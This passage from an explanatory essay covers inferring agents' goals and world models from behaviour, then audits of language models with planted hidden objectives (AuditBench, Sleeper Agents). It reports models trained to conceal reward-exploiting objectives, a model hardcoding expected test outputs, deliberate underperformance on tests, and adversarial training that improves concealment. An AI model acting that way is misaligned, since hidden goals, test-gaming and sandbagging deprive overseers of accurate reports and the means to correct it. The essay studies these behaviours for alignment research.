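Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity "experimental", because better experiments can remove it. The other kind, which they call "representational", arises because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes the best behaviour. The rewards $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $(0, 1/3, 2/3, 1)$ therefore represent the same objective. No experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, but that explanation is rarely of interest.

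They then showed that an experimenter needs few environments if there are no limits on how the environments work. Some environments let the agent choose between pairs of states, which identifies the best and worst states by elimination. Others let it choose between staying in a state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. By adjusting the odds, the experimenter can find each state's reward to any accuracy. Each environment tests many states at once, so about 30 environments would be enough to find the rewards of 1,000 states to within 0.001.

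In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch obtained a stronger result for agents whose training also rewards them for varying their actions. Such an agent's action probabilities show how strongly it prefers one action to another. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are then enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The paper also states that a wrong reward can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change.

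These results assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so, in every environment. Trained networks usually don't, especially in unfamiliar environments, and an experimenter can't test CoinRun agents in every possible game. But the theory explains why moving the coin is so useful. In CoinRun, the state includes the coin's position, and no state in the original training has a coin in the middle of a level, so an experimenter can't infer from the agent's behaviour in training how it would respond to a coin there.

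### A world model is not a goal

The theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* is another reason to hope that robust agents will be legible, because people might be able to recover the agents' causal models. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for agents that receive a goal as an input and can achieve many goals in the same environment.

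They showed how to estimate, from such an agent's choices alone, the probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another. The error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps in the longest goals that the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is the largest share by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and the agent is perfect, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to 0.14.

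The method is to give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways and observe which one it chooses. For example, a robot might be able to achieve its goal by getting through a sticking door either at most $k$ times in ten attempts or more than $k$ times. If the robot aims for more than six when $k = 6$ but at most seven when $k = 7$, the door probably opens about seven times in ten.

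Richens and colleagues tested a version of this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. They also proved that an agent pursuing goals only one step ahead doesn't need such a model.

However, both theorems take the goal as known. In the earlier paper, the researchers know the utility function, which scores the outcomes. In the later one, the experimenter gives the agent its goals. Richens and colleagues explain how their result fits with two older methods:

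| Method | Starts from | Finds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Policy and world model | Goal |
| Richens and colleagues' method | Policy and goal | World model |

Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that we cannot infer both an agent's goal and its world model from its behaviour without further assumptions. Suppose the mouse runs past the cheese to the upper right corner. It could be pursuing the cheese with a model that wrongly puts the cheese in the corner, or it could have an accurate model and be pursuing the corner.

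The same world model can also serve different goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any objective that depends on the model's variables. Levine's example is a drone that could deliver either a pizza or a bomb. It would need much the same map for both, so someone who recovered the map would know a lot about the drone's abilities but little about its purpose.

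Robustness could still indirectly help us infer an agent's goal. If an agent avoids obstacles in thousands of different levels, its model of those levels is probably good, so a failure to pick up the coin is more likely to reflect its objective than a mistake about where the coin is. We can then use the game's true dynamics to infer the goal.

This reasoning requires the agent to be competent at something we have correctly identified. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is not competent at the goals we assume, we can construct a world model that fits its behaviour but is wrong. Someone who wrongly assumed that the mouse was seeking cheese could make this mistake. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead considers all the models that fit what the agent has done so far and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation.

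### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers have recently tried to find hidden objectives in language models, often with tools that examine the models' internals. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and others, who gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and trained it not to reveal this. Three of four human teams found the objective. In another 2025 study, by Jordan Taylor and others, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately doing badly on tests.

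Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, AuditBench, has 56 main models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with a model. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they were useful in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this once in 16 attempts by chatting and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to regulation suggested what to ask about.

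Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to the cheating. The investigator still failed to work out what the model was doing, and asked general questions about puzzles and code. The features were readable, but they revealed only that the model was working on competitive programming problems, not that it was cheating.

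The best tools studied the audited model from the outside, using another language model to write many varied prompts and collecting the audited model's responses. The investigator found 58.0% of the behaviours with the most successful of these tools. Varying the prompts resembles moving the coin, because varied situations are more likely to include one that reveals the hidden behaviour.

These audits may be easier than finding an objective that develops during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a model one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its representations. But their investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the same features.

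### Adversarial training can hide a behaviour

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, raises the opposite worry, that adversarial training can teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of losing it. AuditBench deliberately trains models to hide their behaviours. The researchers searched for prompts that made each model confess to its hidden behaviour, then trained it to answer those prompts without confessing. The models then confessed much less often, but all of them still showed the behaviour more strongly than the original model. The researchers also included more examples of the behaviour in this training, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training usually preserves hidden behaviours.

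The weaker version of this training had the models imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. Averaged across all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the time on the hardest. The hardest group had the stronger training, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of adversarial training alone, because the two groups also learned their behaviours differently. The hardest group learned them from example conversations, and the easiest from documents describing the behaviours.

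A fairer comparison is between models that all learned from documents. With the weaker training, tools that read the models' internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 percentage points compared with chatting alone. Noisy results may have distracted the investigator, as happened with some other tools, but training against confession also seems to have made the internals less useful.

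Adversarial training strengthens whatever the loss rewards. In AuditBench, the loss rewarded concealment, so the models became better at concealing. If the loss rewards a mouse for reaching cheese that is always in the corner, training the mouse against altered pixels may make it run to the corner more reliably.

AuditBench doesn't show whether ordinary robustness training helps an auditor. All its models were trained not to confess, and none were trained to resist small input changes, the kind of training that made image classifiers' features clearer. Elimadi's two versions of GPT-2, which differ only in their adversarial training, would be a better starting point. Researchers could plant the same objective in both and compare how often investigators find it.
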